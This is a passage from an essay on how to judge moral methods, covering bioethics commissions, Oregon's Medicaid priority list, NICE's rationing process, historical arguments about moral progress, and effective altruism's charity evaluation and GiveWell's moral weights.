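The US Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974, after a series of scandals. In the most notorious, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with untreated syphilis for decades to study the disease. The commission's 11 members included doctors, lawyers, scientists and two religious ethicists.

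One of the ethicists was Albert Jonsen, a former Jesuit. He and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to the commission, described its meetings in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). By their account, the members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different reasons for their votes. A Catholic member and a secular member could both object to the same experiment, one because of a religious duty and the other because of its likely consequences. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the members were more certain of their judgements about cases than of any principle.

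Two theologians had disagreed about research on children that can't benefit them. Paul Ramsey argued that it is always wrong, because children can't consent. Richard McCormick thought that parents could consent to low-risk research on a child's behalf, because the child ought to be willing to help others. The commission sorted studies by risk and by whether they might help the child. Parents could agree to studies no riskier than everyday life or a routine check-up. A slightly riskier study that offered the child no benefit also had to promise important knowledge about the child's own condition. US regulations still use these categories.

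This approach, casuistry, reasons from clear cases to harder ones. It makes good use of existing agreement, but it didn't eliminate disagreement. Anyone who accepted Ramsey's principle would still have rejected part of the scheme. David Louisell, a law professor on the commission, dissented from some of its recommendations on research involving fetuses, where even the clear cases were disputed.

The commission also wrote the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In *Public Moral Discourse*, Brock describes the commission's recommendations as resting on these principles, which is nearly the reverse of Jonsen and Toulmin's account. The dates partly support Jonsen and Toulmin, because the commission finished its reports on fetuses, prisoners and children before it completed the Belmont Report.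 But the members had been discussing the principles since early 1976, so the principles may have influenced some of the later reports. Jonsen and Toulmin were also defending casuistry, and may have remembered the meetings in a way that suited their argument.

### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People reach one when they accept the same outcome, and perhaps a modest rule that covers it, without agreeing on the deeper theory that would justify it. For example, many people want to protect endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, others because they worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can vote for the same law without settling which reason is best.

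Sunstein thought agreeing on practice without agreeing on principle was especially useful for judges, who have little time and have to work with colleagues they disagree with. It also shows respect for the losing side, because the court hasn't declared their deepest beliefs false, and it leaves room for views to change. He accepted that such agreements can be unjust, and that people sometimes need a deeper theory to see why.

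These agreements could also be evidence that the verdicts are correct. Suppose three people hold different moral theories, and each theory actually supports the same verdict. If any of the theories is true, the verdict is right, even if nobody knows which one is true. This is a better reason for confidence than a bare majority vote.

Trusting a verdict because several moral theories support it depends on two assumptions. The first is that at least one of the theories is right about the case, but a group can easily share a blind spot. The second is that the theories support the verdict independently. If people decide on the verdict first and then adjust their theories to fit it, as Schwitzgebel suspected philosophers of doing with trolley cases, their agreement is only as trustworthy as their initial reaction.

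The 14-day limit on embryo research lacks this kind of support, because many people accepted it as a compromise that was wrong by their own theory. Anyone who thought embryos were people wanted a ban, while those who thought they were mere cells had no reason to stop at 14 days. A compromise can still be the most sensible choice for people who are unsure which theory is right, and it may prevent conflict. But when it is nobody's first choice, the number of people who accept it is weak evidence that it is correct.

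The staff of the charitable fund could reach either kind of agreement. If they all concluded, for different reasons, that a campaign against battery cages was worth funding, their agreement would be some evidence that it was. But if they split the $10 million equally to end an argument, that would be no evidence that hens and children deserve $5 million each.

Brock explains why commissions try hard to avoid settling moral questions by a vote. A legislature can decide by majority to build a park, but it would be odd for a commission to announce, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-saving treatment. He thinks only the quality of the arguments can settle such a question. Commissions therefore have a reason to publish their arguments, and readers have a reason to judge those arguments themselves, even when the members were unanimous.

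### Oregon's list

Oregon tried a formula instead. In 1987 the state stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. In 1989 the state decided to extend Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. An 11-member commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

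For its first list, in 1990, the commission used a computer to rank more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness score = cost of treatment / (average improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts)

The improvement was measured on a scale from 0 to 1, based partly on a telephone survey of about a thousand residents. A lower score meant a higher place on the list. The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991).

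| Treatment | Improvement | Years | Cost | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splint for a painful jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | 122.2 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 122.5 | 377 |

(The commission calculated the scores before rounding the other figures.)

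An ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb, can kill the woman. The formula still ranked tooth caps just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy because caps are so cheap. Capping one tooth produces the equivalent of about a third of a year of healthy life and the surgery produces 34 years, but the surgery costs as much as 105 caps, which together also produce about 34 healthy years.

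The ranking caused an outcry, and the commissioners withdrew the list. Appendix operations, ranked 377th, might still have been covered, since the legislature might have funded everything down to that point and well beyond. But few people were willing to trust a method that ranked jaw splints above appendix operations.

Commissioners replaced the formula with 17 broad categories of care, which they ranked themselves. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, and treatments that do little for anyone came last. Within each category they ranked treatments mainly by benefit, so cost mattered much less. They then moved individual treatments by hand when a position looked wrong. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that they had moved more than half of the treatments by at least 25 places. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy ended up in the top ten.

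The federal government rejected this version in 1992, partly because the survey had asked people to rate disabilities that most of them didn't have. Oregon removed the survey results, and the programme began in February 1994. The state used versions of the list for three decades.

### Was the formula wrong?

The commissioners had no independent check on their method, so they compared the list it produced with their own sense of which treatments mattered most and changed the method until the two roughly agreed. Reflective equilibrium recommends this, but the later list's good fit with their judgement is no evidence that the list was correct, because they had moved hundreds of treatments to produce that fit.

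People have explained the first list's failure in different ways. David Eddy, another physician who studied it, put much of the blame on poor data, such as inaccurate costs and categories that lumped very different patients together. Hadorn thought there was a deeper problem, that cost-effectiveness conflicted with the "rule of rescue", a term Jonsen coined in 1986 for the powerful feeling that we must save an identifiable person from death if we can. A third possibility is that the formula was right and the public misread the ranking. People who saw "tooth cap" above "ectopic pregnancy" may have compared one tooth with one life, when the formula compared 105 teeth with one life.

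This third explanation is plausible because people are bad at taking numbers into account, as the study of oil-soaked seabirds showed. But many people would probably still choose to save the woman even if they knew about the 105 teeth. They may believe that no number of small benefits can outweigh a life. Philosophers still disagree about that, so we can't tell from Oregon's experience whether the officials corrected a moral error or introduced one.

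The episode does show the value of checking a formula's results before using it. The public reaction exposed the designers' assumption, built in without much discussion, that small benefits to many people add up to the same value as a large benefit to one. The fund's director could do the same by listing the strangest recommendations a procedure for dividing money would produce and asking which assumption led to each one.

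### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, whose version of reflective equilibrium appeared earlier, thought that Oregon had run into problems that moral theory hadn't solved. These were when small benefits to many people should outweigh a large benefit to a few, how much priority to give the sickest patients, and whether to send resources where they do the most good or give everyone a fair chance. People who have thought hard about these questions still disagree, but health bodies have to make decisions anyway.

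Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore proposed a fair process for making such decisions. They called it "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

1. **Publicity.** The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited money.
3. **Revision and appeals.** People can challenge a decision, and the body can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
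4. **Regulation.** Someone makes sure that the body meets the other three conditions.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new medicines the health service in England should pay for, adopted these four conditions in its guidance on social value judgements. It publishes draft decisions, asks for comments, and lets drug companies and patient groups appeal. Researchers have also used the conditions to assess how Canadian hospitals and cancer agencies set priorities.

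Openness of this kind makes it easier to see what a body has assumed, but a body can meet all four conditions and still change its answer. From 2009 NICE gave extra weight to medicines that extended the lives of people who would otherwise die within about two years. In 2022 it replaced this with extra weight for severe illness, whether or not the patient was close to death. It published its reasons and consulted the public both times. The new policy gave some patients with serious long-term conditions more priority and some with terminal cancer less. If there is a right answer about who deserves priority, at least one of the two policies was wrong about these patients.

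John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. If one person cuts a cake and chooses last, everyone can expect equal slices, and we know independently that equal slices are fair. A criminal trial also aims at an independent standard, convicting only the guilty, but it sometimes fails. A fair bet has no independent standard, so whatever result it produces is fair.

Critics of Daniels and Sabin object that rationing is less like a bet, where any outcome is fair if the bet was fair, than like a trial, where a fair procedure can still reach the wrong verdict. A health body could publish its reasons, hear every appeal and still deny treatment to people with a rare disease who had a just claim to it. If so, its procedure gives people a reason to comply with the decision but not to believe it is right, much as Estlund argued about democracy. Daniels and Sabin could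 reply that when fair-minded people can't agree on what justice requires, there is no better way to decide. That may be true, but the best available procedure may still not be very reliable.

The relevance condition also brings back some of the disagreement that the process was meant to avoid, since people have to decide who is fair-minded. Two people who disagree about whether a patient's age matters may each regard the other's reason as irrelevant.

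Another weakness is that the people who lose most from a decision may never know it. In 2015 the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that England's health service produces an extra year of healthy life for about every £13,000 it spends. At the time, NICE routinely approved medicines that cost up to £30,000 per healthy year. If the estimate is right, other patients lost more than two healthy years for each one gained from a medicine at that price, because the money came out of their care. A company can appeal if NICE rejects its medicine, but a patient who dies because a clinic had fewer nurses doesn't know there was a decision to appeal against.

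Outside pressure can also affect an open process. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise NICE's usual limit from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per year of healthy life, as part of a deal that protected British medicines from American tariffs. The deal may have been sensible for the country, but the increase wasn't based on any finding that a year of healthy life was worth £5,000 more.

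### Commissions that left less behind

People who defend leaving deep questions open usually cite Warnock and the National Commission, a biased sample. The US advisory board that proposed the 14-day limit in 1979 lost its funding soon afterwards, and the government never acted on its report. In 1994 another US panel endorsed much the same limit. President Clinton rejected part of its advice the day he received it, and in 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

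In 1990, Germany banned embryo research and Britain passed a law letting it continue under licence. Both countries had access to the same science and much the same arguments. The difference seems to be due more to each country's politics and history than to how well its commissions reasoned.

In the 1980s Congress set up the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, overseen by a board of members of Congress. The board deadlocked over abortion, and the committee closed in 1989 without completing a report. To estimate how often commissions succeed, we would need a full list of those that governments appointed, including ones like this. Even then, we would be measuring how often governments took the advice, not whether it was right. The British government that took Warnock's advice had no better way of checking it than the American governments that didn't take their own commissions' advice.

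## The historical record: which methods were right early

People still argue about the 14-day limit and Oregon's list, so neither gives us a settled answer to check a method against. Older questions may be more useful. In the early 18th century very few Europeans thought slavery was wrong, and now almost nobody defends it in public. In many countries opinion has also changed on votes for women and on homosexuality. If one way of thinking led people to today's views while nearly everyone around them disagreed, we might have a reason to trust it on open questions, such as how much a hen counts morally.

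### Future-proof ethics

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, began a series of essays on what he called "future-proof ethics". He wanted a way to make decisions that would still look good after much more moral progress. He doubted that common sense could do this, because ordinary people have approved of slavery, wife-beating, torture and hanging men for homosexuality. They picked up those views much as we picked up ours, from the people around them.

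Karnofsky's alternative is to choose a few principles and apply them consistently. People can examine a handful of principles much more closely than thousands of separate reactions, and can pick ones that prejudice is unlikely to have produced. He compares this to physics, where anyone can guess how a falling vase will behave, but the law of gravity also works in situations nobody has seen.

One of his principles is a minimal utilitarianism, on which any two benefits have a fixed exchange rate. Enough small benefits can then outweigh any harm, as Oregon's first list assumed about tooth caps. The main argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that everyone ranks risky options in the consistent way that expected-value reasoning requires, and that a planner does too. Suppose also that the planner has no preference between two options whenever nobody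 else has one. Then the planner must be ranking options by a weighted sum of everyone's welfare:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the first person's welfare and *w*₁ is its weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, or who belongs in the sum.

To decide who counts morally, Karnofsky adds sentientism, the view that anything capable of pleasure or suffering does. Fund staff who adopted his method would therefore have to include the hens, but would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

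Karnofsky never fully accepted the method. He used it for questions such as where to donate, but kept to rules against lying and breaking promises regardless of the calculation. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he said that he regretted the title of the series and was less than half convinced by this way of thinking. In one of his objections, you could spend 35 cents to stop an asteroid from destroying Cleveland. A strict utilitarian might calculate that the 35 cents would do more good by slightly reducing the risk of human extinction, because so many people could live in the future. By that reasoning you should let the asteroid hit, which almost nobody would do.

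Karnofsky also told Wiblin and Harris that strict impartiality breaks down if the universe might be infinite. Any donation could then help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many others. Depending on the order in which we count these people, the donation harms a thousand for each one it helps or helps a thousand for each one it harms. Neither order is correct, so the sum has no answer. He concludes that we have to care about some people more than others, which removes one of the principles that was supposed to make the method trustworthy. Counting only the foreseeable effects on Earth avoids the problem, but it already gives up strict impartiality.

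### The track-record argument

Some philosophers think history supports utilitarianism. Jeremy Bentham, who founded it, and John Stuart Mill, its best-known defender, held many views that were unpopular then and are widespread now. Between them, they opposed slavery and supported women's rights, freedom of speech and the decriminalisation of homosexuality. Vacchablogga's *The argument from predictive success* (2019), a philosophy blog post, quotes William MacAskill, who compares these claims to the successful predictions of a scientific theory. It also quotes Julia Markovits, who isn't a utilitarian but says Bentham's record "counts heavily in favor" of the theory.

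Being right early matters because the answer is unlikely to have been copied from popular opinion. If philosophers today noticed that their theory denied women the vote, they would adjust it until it didn't. In 1789 the pressure was against votes for women, so someone whose theory supported them had probably not just fitted it to what most people believed.

Vacchablogga separates two versions of the argument. On the stronger one, the best explanation of all these early successes is that utilitarianism is true. But there is a more modest explanation, which is that Bentham and Mill refused to treat groups of people differently without a good reason. That alone could have led them to oppose slavery and support women's rights, and plenty of Kantians and Christians now accept it too. Vacchablogga points out that it doesn't explain their other successes, such as opposing capital punishment, and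 that a single explanation for everything would be simpler. That is a fair point in general, but capital punishment is a poor example, because people still disagree about it. (Mill himself defended it for the worst murders in an 1868 speech to Parliament.)

If the modest explanation is right, Bentham's record supports only the principle of rejecting arbitrary distinctions. That doesn't settle the question about hens, because the fund's staff disagree about whether species is an arbitrary distinction.

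The weaker version of the argument is that utilitarianism is closer to the truth than Immanuel Kant's ethics. MacAskill supported this by contrasting Bentham's and Mill's most admired claims with some of Kant's strangest, such as that masturbation is worse than suicide. Vacchablogga objects that this compares the utilitarians' best claims with Kant's worst. A fairer comparison would include the best and worst claims of each thinker.

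| | Views that have aged well | Views that have aged badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham | Abolishing slavery, decriminalising homosexuality | Forcing beggars into privately run workhouses |
| Mill | Votes for women, free speech | Despotic rule over colonised peoples |
| Kant | Condemning colonial conquest, representative government | Condemning organ donation and masturbation |

Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought that "a vigorous despotism" could be the best government for peoples he considered backward. Kant wrote some very racist things, but in 1795 he condemned what Europeans had done in America, Africa and India. Bentham and Mill may still have a better record than Kant, though by a smaller margin than the usual lists suggest.

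Bentham and Mill may also have been ahead for reasons other than their theory. Both were English, and several of their causes had English supporters long before either of them wrote. The Quaker Margaret Fell defended women's right to preach in 1666. Humphrey Primatt published a book against cruelty to animals in 1776, 13 years before Bentham's main work on ethics. Bentham recalled first becoming aware of the position of women when he was 11, presumably before he had a moral theory. Mill learned utilitarianism from his father and from Bentham, so their two cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

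We may also remember the utilitarians whose causes won and forget the rest. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen was a utilitarian, and in 1873 he published a book attacking Mill's views on liberty and women's equality. If we leave Stephen out of the record, utilitarianism will look like a better guide than it was.

Other methods also had early successes. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, sixty years before Bentham was born, and their main argument was the Golden Rule. But being right early about slavery does not make someone reliable in general. William Wilberforce, the evangelical Christian who led the campaign in Parliament against the slave trade, also founded a society that had a publisher jailed for selling Thomas Paine's attack on the Bible.

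### Progress or only change?

A more basic objection is that we call Bentham ahead of his time because we agree with him. A devout Christian from the year 1400 would see the same changes as decline. If our views are wrong, Bentham's record shows only that he held the same wrong views earlier.

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky replies that by progress he means changes the reader would consider improvements, for instance because they came from better knowledge and reasoning, rather than whatever change comes next. This makes the aim coherent even for people who don't believe in objective moral truth, but readers with different ideas of improvement will score the same method differently.

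It would help to know whether moral opinion tends to move towards the truth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether moral progress might be a random walk that happened to end well. MacAskill replied that it generally isn't random, because many forces act on what people believe. That seems right, but some of those forces, such as profit and conquest, have no obvious connection to moral truth.

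If societies had repeatedly reached the same conclusion independently, that would be evidence that they were responding to something real, but this didn't happen with slavery. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, notes that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but that no lasting moral campaign against it arose before the British one in the 18th century. It takes this as a clue that abolition was not inevitable. A discovery can be lucky and still correct, and modern physics also developed only once, but the lack of independent agreement removes one possible reason for confidence that abolition was right.

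Later opinion isn't always better. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that most of the world abolished slavery and serfdom in the 19th century, and then communist and fascist governments used forced labour on an enormous scale in the 20th. The popular idea that moral concern keeps expanding to more beings is also partly an illusion. Many past societies felt strong obligations to dead ancestors and sacred animals. We don't count the loss of those obligations as a narrowing of concern, because we think they were mistaken.

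### Judging how opinion changed

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks for a way to call abolition progress without assuming that the abolitionists were right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process that changed people's minds. If a society changed its view by reducing bias, or by trying a new arrangement and learning from the result, that is some reason to think the new view is better.

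In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson uses Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, as an example of bias. Condorcet thought that women should have equal rights immediately, because existing laws violated their rights. He thought that slavery violated rights too, but his plan would have kept most people born into it enslaved for decades, partly to protect their owners' fortunes. Anderson takes this difference as a sign of racial bias. Plenty of men opposed equality for women, yet Condorcet didn't ask women to wait, which weakens the objection that he proposed gradual abolition only because owners would never have accepted anything faster.

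Powerful people tend to believe that the rules suit everyone. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves steadily escaped north, while no stream of free workers headed south to ask for enslavement. She compares methods for correcting the biases of the powerful to double-blind drug trials, which make results more trustworthy but don't guarantee that they are right.

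The escapes are good evidence because they refute a factual claim in a way that even a slaveholder ought to have accepted. Arguments from principle, such as the Golden Rule, had much less effect. According to Anderson (2015), they largely failed to overcome the prejudices of people who lived with slavery.

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats what happened after emancipation as a set of experiments. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labour, and the freed people fought over the terms. She argues that in each case they gained more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments alone would have given them.

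Deciding whose objections count is harder. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson says that hundreds of thousands of people organising against an institution is very strong evidence that we can't all accept it. But hundreds of thousands of Confederate soldiers fought to keep slavery. Anderson could answer that slaveholders were defending their power over other people and had never been slaves themselves. That is a good answer, but it relies on a moral judgement about which objections to take seriously.

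Anderson also draws broad conclusions from the history of one institution. She says that only disruption from below really forces change in cases of mass oppression. That can't be true of every excluded group, because many countries have passed laws to protect animals and small children, who can't organise. Hens can at least provide evidence of the kind escaping slaves did. In experiments, hens about to lay will push through heavily weighted doors to reach a nest box.

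Philip Kitcher, another philosopher influenced by Dewey, studies three changes: the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women, and growing acceptance of same-sex love. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he treats moral progress as moving away from a problem, which doesn't require an ideal to aim at, just as a doctor can make a patient better without knowing what perfect health is. Kitcher recommends discussions that include more of the people affected, use better information, and look for solutions everyone can tolerate. He also wants societies to listen systematically to complaints and review the roles they assign different groups, without waiting for a revolt.

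Inclusive discussion would probably have exposed some past mistakes sooner. But Kitcher already approves of the result in the three historical cases. To measure its reliability, we would also have to count the times when inclusive discussion led to something worse and when a narrower process led to something better. For example, France abolished the death penalty in 1981 although about 60% of the public wanted to keep it, and many people now regard abolition as progress.

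One could remove the need for an independent check by saying that moral progress consists of using a better method, rather than merely resulting from it. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines this idea, using Kitcher's theory as a test case. The drawback is that a country whose discussions met the standard would have made progress no matter how it then decided to treat people or animals.

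### Our own mistakes

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it, because nearly every past society did. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the next generation were the first in history to get everything important right.

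This argument also uses present opinion to judge the past, but it is less open to the charge of circularity. It concludes that a society can be confident and badly wrong, which follows whether or not present opinion is correct. If we are right about slavery, most past societies were confidently wrong about it, and if we are wrong, we are confidently wrong ourselves.

Williams has a second argument, which doesn't depend on history. Suppose you are 95% sure that each of 15 practices, such as abortion, imprisonment and meat-eating, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that you are right about all of them is

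0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

So there is a 54% chance that at least one of the practices is a catastrophe. This figure assumes that the risks are independent, and it changes a lot if they aren't. If a single underlying error would make you wrong about all 15 practices or none, the chance is 5%. If no two of them can be catastrophes at once, it is 75%. Williams thinks 54% is too low, because some possible mistakes exclude each other (we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently) and because there are many more than 15 of them.

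Playing safe on every issue is impossible for the same reason, since a society that fights too few wars may abandon people to tyrants. Williams recommends that societies spend much more on moral and scientific research, and keep the ability to change course. In 1861 the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The states never ratified it, but if they had, the country would have struggled to abolish slavery even after changing its mind. The fund could follow this advice by saving some of its $10 million and not promising to support any cause forever.

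### A fair backtest

A list of famous reformers is weak evidence, but a careful backtest could improve on it. The people running it would have to make most of their choices before seeing any results:

1. Write down the method precisely enough that two people who apply it separately will usually get the same answer.
2. Choose the questions by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as a random sample of the moral questions in petitions to the British Parliament between 1780 and 1830.
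3. Decide when a question counts as settled, and how to score partial successes.
4. Collect the answers of everyone who used the method, including people like Stephen, and give them to scorers who don't know who wrote them.
5. Score ordinary opinion at the time, and any rival methods, on the same questions.

A list of famous reforms would make a poor sample for testing methods, because ordinary opinion was wrong about everything on it. Suppose that ordinary opinion in 1800 agreed with ours on 80 out of 100 moral questions. Someone who always disagreed with their neighbours would score 20% on all 100 questions, but 100% on the 20 where opinion later changed.

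Scoring would be difficult too. Condorcet wanted to end slavery, but not soon. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes many opponents of slavery who answered racists by saying that slavery had damaged enslaved people's minds or morals, some of whom used this to argue against immediate emancipation. More than 60 countries still criminalise gay sex, so a scorer who required worldwide agreement would have to leave that question out.

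Using historical records avoids the hindsight philosophers would have if they applied each method to the questions of 1800 today, since they already know which answers are now popular. But it also makes it harder to separate a method from the character of the people who used it.

Imagine that a method gets 12 out of 15 questions right in such a test, and ordinary opinion gets six.

| | Ordinary opinion right | Ordinary opinion wrong |
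|---|---|---|
| Method right | 4 | 8 |
| Method wrong | 2 | 1 |

If a method disagreed with ordinary opinion on ten questions and was right on eight of them, that would be some evidence that it was better than the common sense of its day. If it were no better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the method would be right on eight or more about 5% of the time.

We would have much less evidence about how reliable the method was. With 12 right out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for its true reliability runs from about 52% to 96%. The lower end is just below even the 53% that the fund's director needed. With 120 right out of 150, the interval would shrink to from about 73% to 86%, but it would be hard to find 150 moral questions that people have since settled.

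Those calculations treat the 15 questions as independent, but a single belief in equality could have produced the right answers on votes for women, education for women and the right to divorce. If the 15 questions amount to only five independent ones, with four right, the interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

Testing many methods and reporting the best can also mislead us, because the best may just have been lucky. Someone who answered 15 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get 12 or more right only about 1.8% of the time. But if 40 philosophers did this, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them did that well, and that might be the philosopher we remember.

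A backtest can be informative even if a few of today's settled views are wrong, provided that most are right. Suppose a method agrees with settled opinion on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and settled opinion is wrong on 10% of them. The method's true accuracy on those questions ranges from 70%, if it shares all of our mistakes, to 90%, if it avoids them all.

A high score might not carry over to open questions. Opinion settled where it did partly because slaves, women and gay people campaigned for themselves. Hens and people who don't exist yet can't do that, so a method could do very well on the past disputes and still be no better than chance on questions about them.

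## Effective altruism and charity evaluators

For more than a decade, effective altruists have treated "how can I do the most good?" as a research question. They publish many of their calculations, including the moral judgements behind them, so outsiders can see how they reached a conclusion and how it changed.

### A question or an ideology?

In the well-known *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, Helen Toner describes effective altruism as the question of how to do the most good with the resources available, and says nobody has to accept a particular answer to take part. She contrasts this with feminism, which has an answer to whether men and women should be equal, and secularism, which has one about the church's role in government.

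James Fodor, writing for other effective altruists, replied that the question favours some answers because it assumes that we can compare the value of very different causes, that producing good consequences is central to morality, and that our historical ties to people matter little. Someone who thinks their country owes reparations to a former colony, for example, wouldn't begin by asking where a dollar does the most good.

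Fodor made a similar point about methods, noting that members rely heavily on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophical arguments, and seldom on ethnography or historical case studies. The usual argument for AI safety research is that experts take the problem seriously, the stakes are enormous and few people work on it. Fodor argued that the same reasoning supports looking for alternatives to capitalism, or investigating which religion, if any, is true, since some religions threaten unbelievers with eternal punishment. He found almost no discussion of either idea among members, who may have had good reasons to reject both but hadn't given them.

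Every inquiry starts from some question, so Fodor's point isn't a decisive objection, but it does identify answers that the movement would struggle to reach. A member could recommend reparations, but only if they also turned out to do the most good. Toner's description may work better as an aim than as a description of the movement. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good*, written after a year of close contact with the movement, reports that many members want effective altruism to be a question but that in practice it has mostly been an ideology.

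Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, rejects the claim that effective altruism is independent of any moral theory. She argues that talk of doing "the most good" makes sense only if we can judge actions from a detached standpoint, by the amount of value they produce. Philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch thought that seeing what matters takes a trained sensitivity to particular situations. On that view, we sometimes ought to help people and sometimes ought to give them what they are owed, and there is no single quantity to maximise.

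Crary thinks this affects where the money goes. In 2019, Animal Charity Evaluators recommended eight charities that worked on farmed animals. Six of them mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of those six charities' short-term effects than in estimates of what changing the whole system would achieve. Crary suspects a bias towards whatever is easiest to measure.

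Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that the movement needs only the modest moral premise that promoting people's welfare is very important and should be one of the main projects in a person's life. People who believe in rights, or in special duties to their families, can accept that. Chappell also argues that effective altruists should support systemic change if the evidence as a whole suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that critics who favour such change have no reason to prefer it if the evidence doesn't suggest this.

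That is a good reply to someone who thinks systemic change would do more good. It doesn't answer Crary's deeper objection, because she denies that we can rank all options by how much good they do. Her own view raises McGrath's puzzle about recognising experts, because if moral knowledge takes a trained sensitivity, we need to know whose sensitivity is well trained.

Chappell's discussion of a dispute about schooling shows how the movement's question can build in moral assumptions. The head of Oxfam GB said his charity shouldn't work only where schooling is cheap, as in Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan. Chappell answers that if the money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan abandons 900 more children. This is convincing if every child's schooling counts equally, but someone who gives extra weight to the worst off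 could accept the arithmetic and still choose South Sudan.

### Criticising other people's charities

In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim finds a conflict between two things effective altruists say. In reply to critics, they have said that people can start from many different moral views, support different causes and use different kinds of evidence. But they also say that people who donate to other charities are making a mistake. Training a guide dog costs $40,000 to $50,000, for example, while preventing someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, costs $20 to $100. Lim argues that guide-dog donors may have started from a different moral view rather than made a mistake.

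The argument works for a donor who feels a special duty to blind people in their own country. It works less well for a donor who simply wants to help blind people, because by their own standard, preventing at least 400 cases of blindness is better than providing one guide dog. So a critic needs to find out which of these the donor is trying to do.

Chappell largely gives up the criticism that Lim objects to. He thinks it is generally unreasonable to criticise someone who supports an excellent cause for not choosing a better one, even though the other choice would have been better.

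### How GiveWell compares a death with an income

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator founded in 2007, looks for the most cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries. It directed $397 million in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*. To compare a charity that prevents deaths with one that gives out cash, it assigns each outcome a moral weight.

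GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. Preventing a death is worth 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a forty-year-old. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3. A programme that prevented the deaths of 100 one-year-olds, at 127 each, would score 12,700. Curing 100 cases of clubfoot for 50 years would score about 2,725, because GiveWell counts each year with the condition as a loss of 23.7% of a healthy year.

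The moral weights GiveWell gives to different outcomes have changed a good deal. In 2008 it preferred to leave such judgements to donors. By 2017 it was combining weights chosen by its staff, although they knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help. The results also changed when employees joined or left. GiveWell then paid for a survey in Ghana and Kenya, and in 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages.

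| Outcome | Early 2019 | Late 2019 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preventing a young child's death | 48 | 100 | 116 |
| Preventing an older person's death | 85 | 100 | 73 |

(The last column gives averages for people who die of malaria under and over the age of five.)

Under the weights used in early 2019, preventing 15 deaths of older people would have scored higher than preventing 20 deaths of young children, by 1,275 to 960. Under the current weights, preventing the children's deaths scores higher, by 2,320 to 1,095.

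GiveWell set the value of a life relative to income using the survey and the earlier staff weights. To decide how that value varies with age, it gave 60% of the weight to donors' answers, 30% to years of life lost, and 10% to the weights of one staff member whose views were near the middle.

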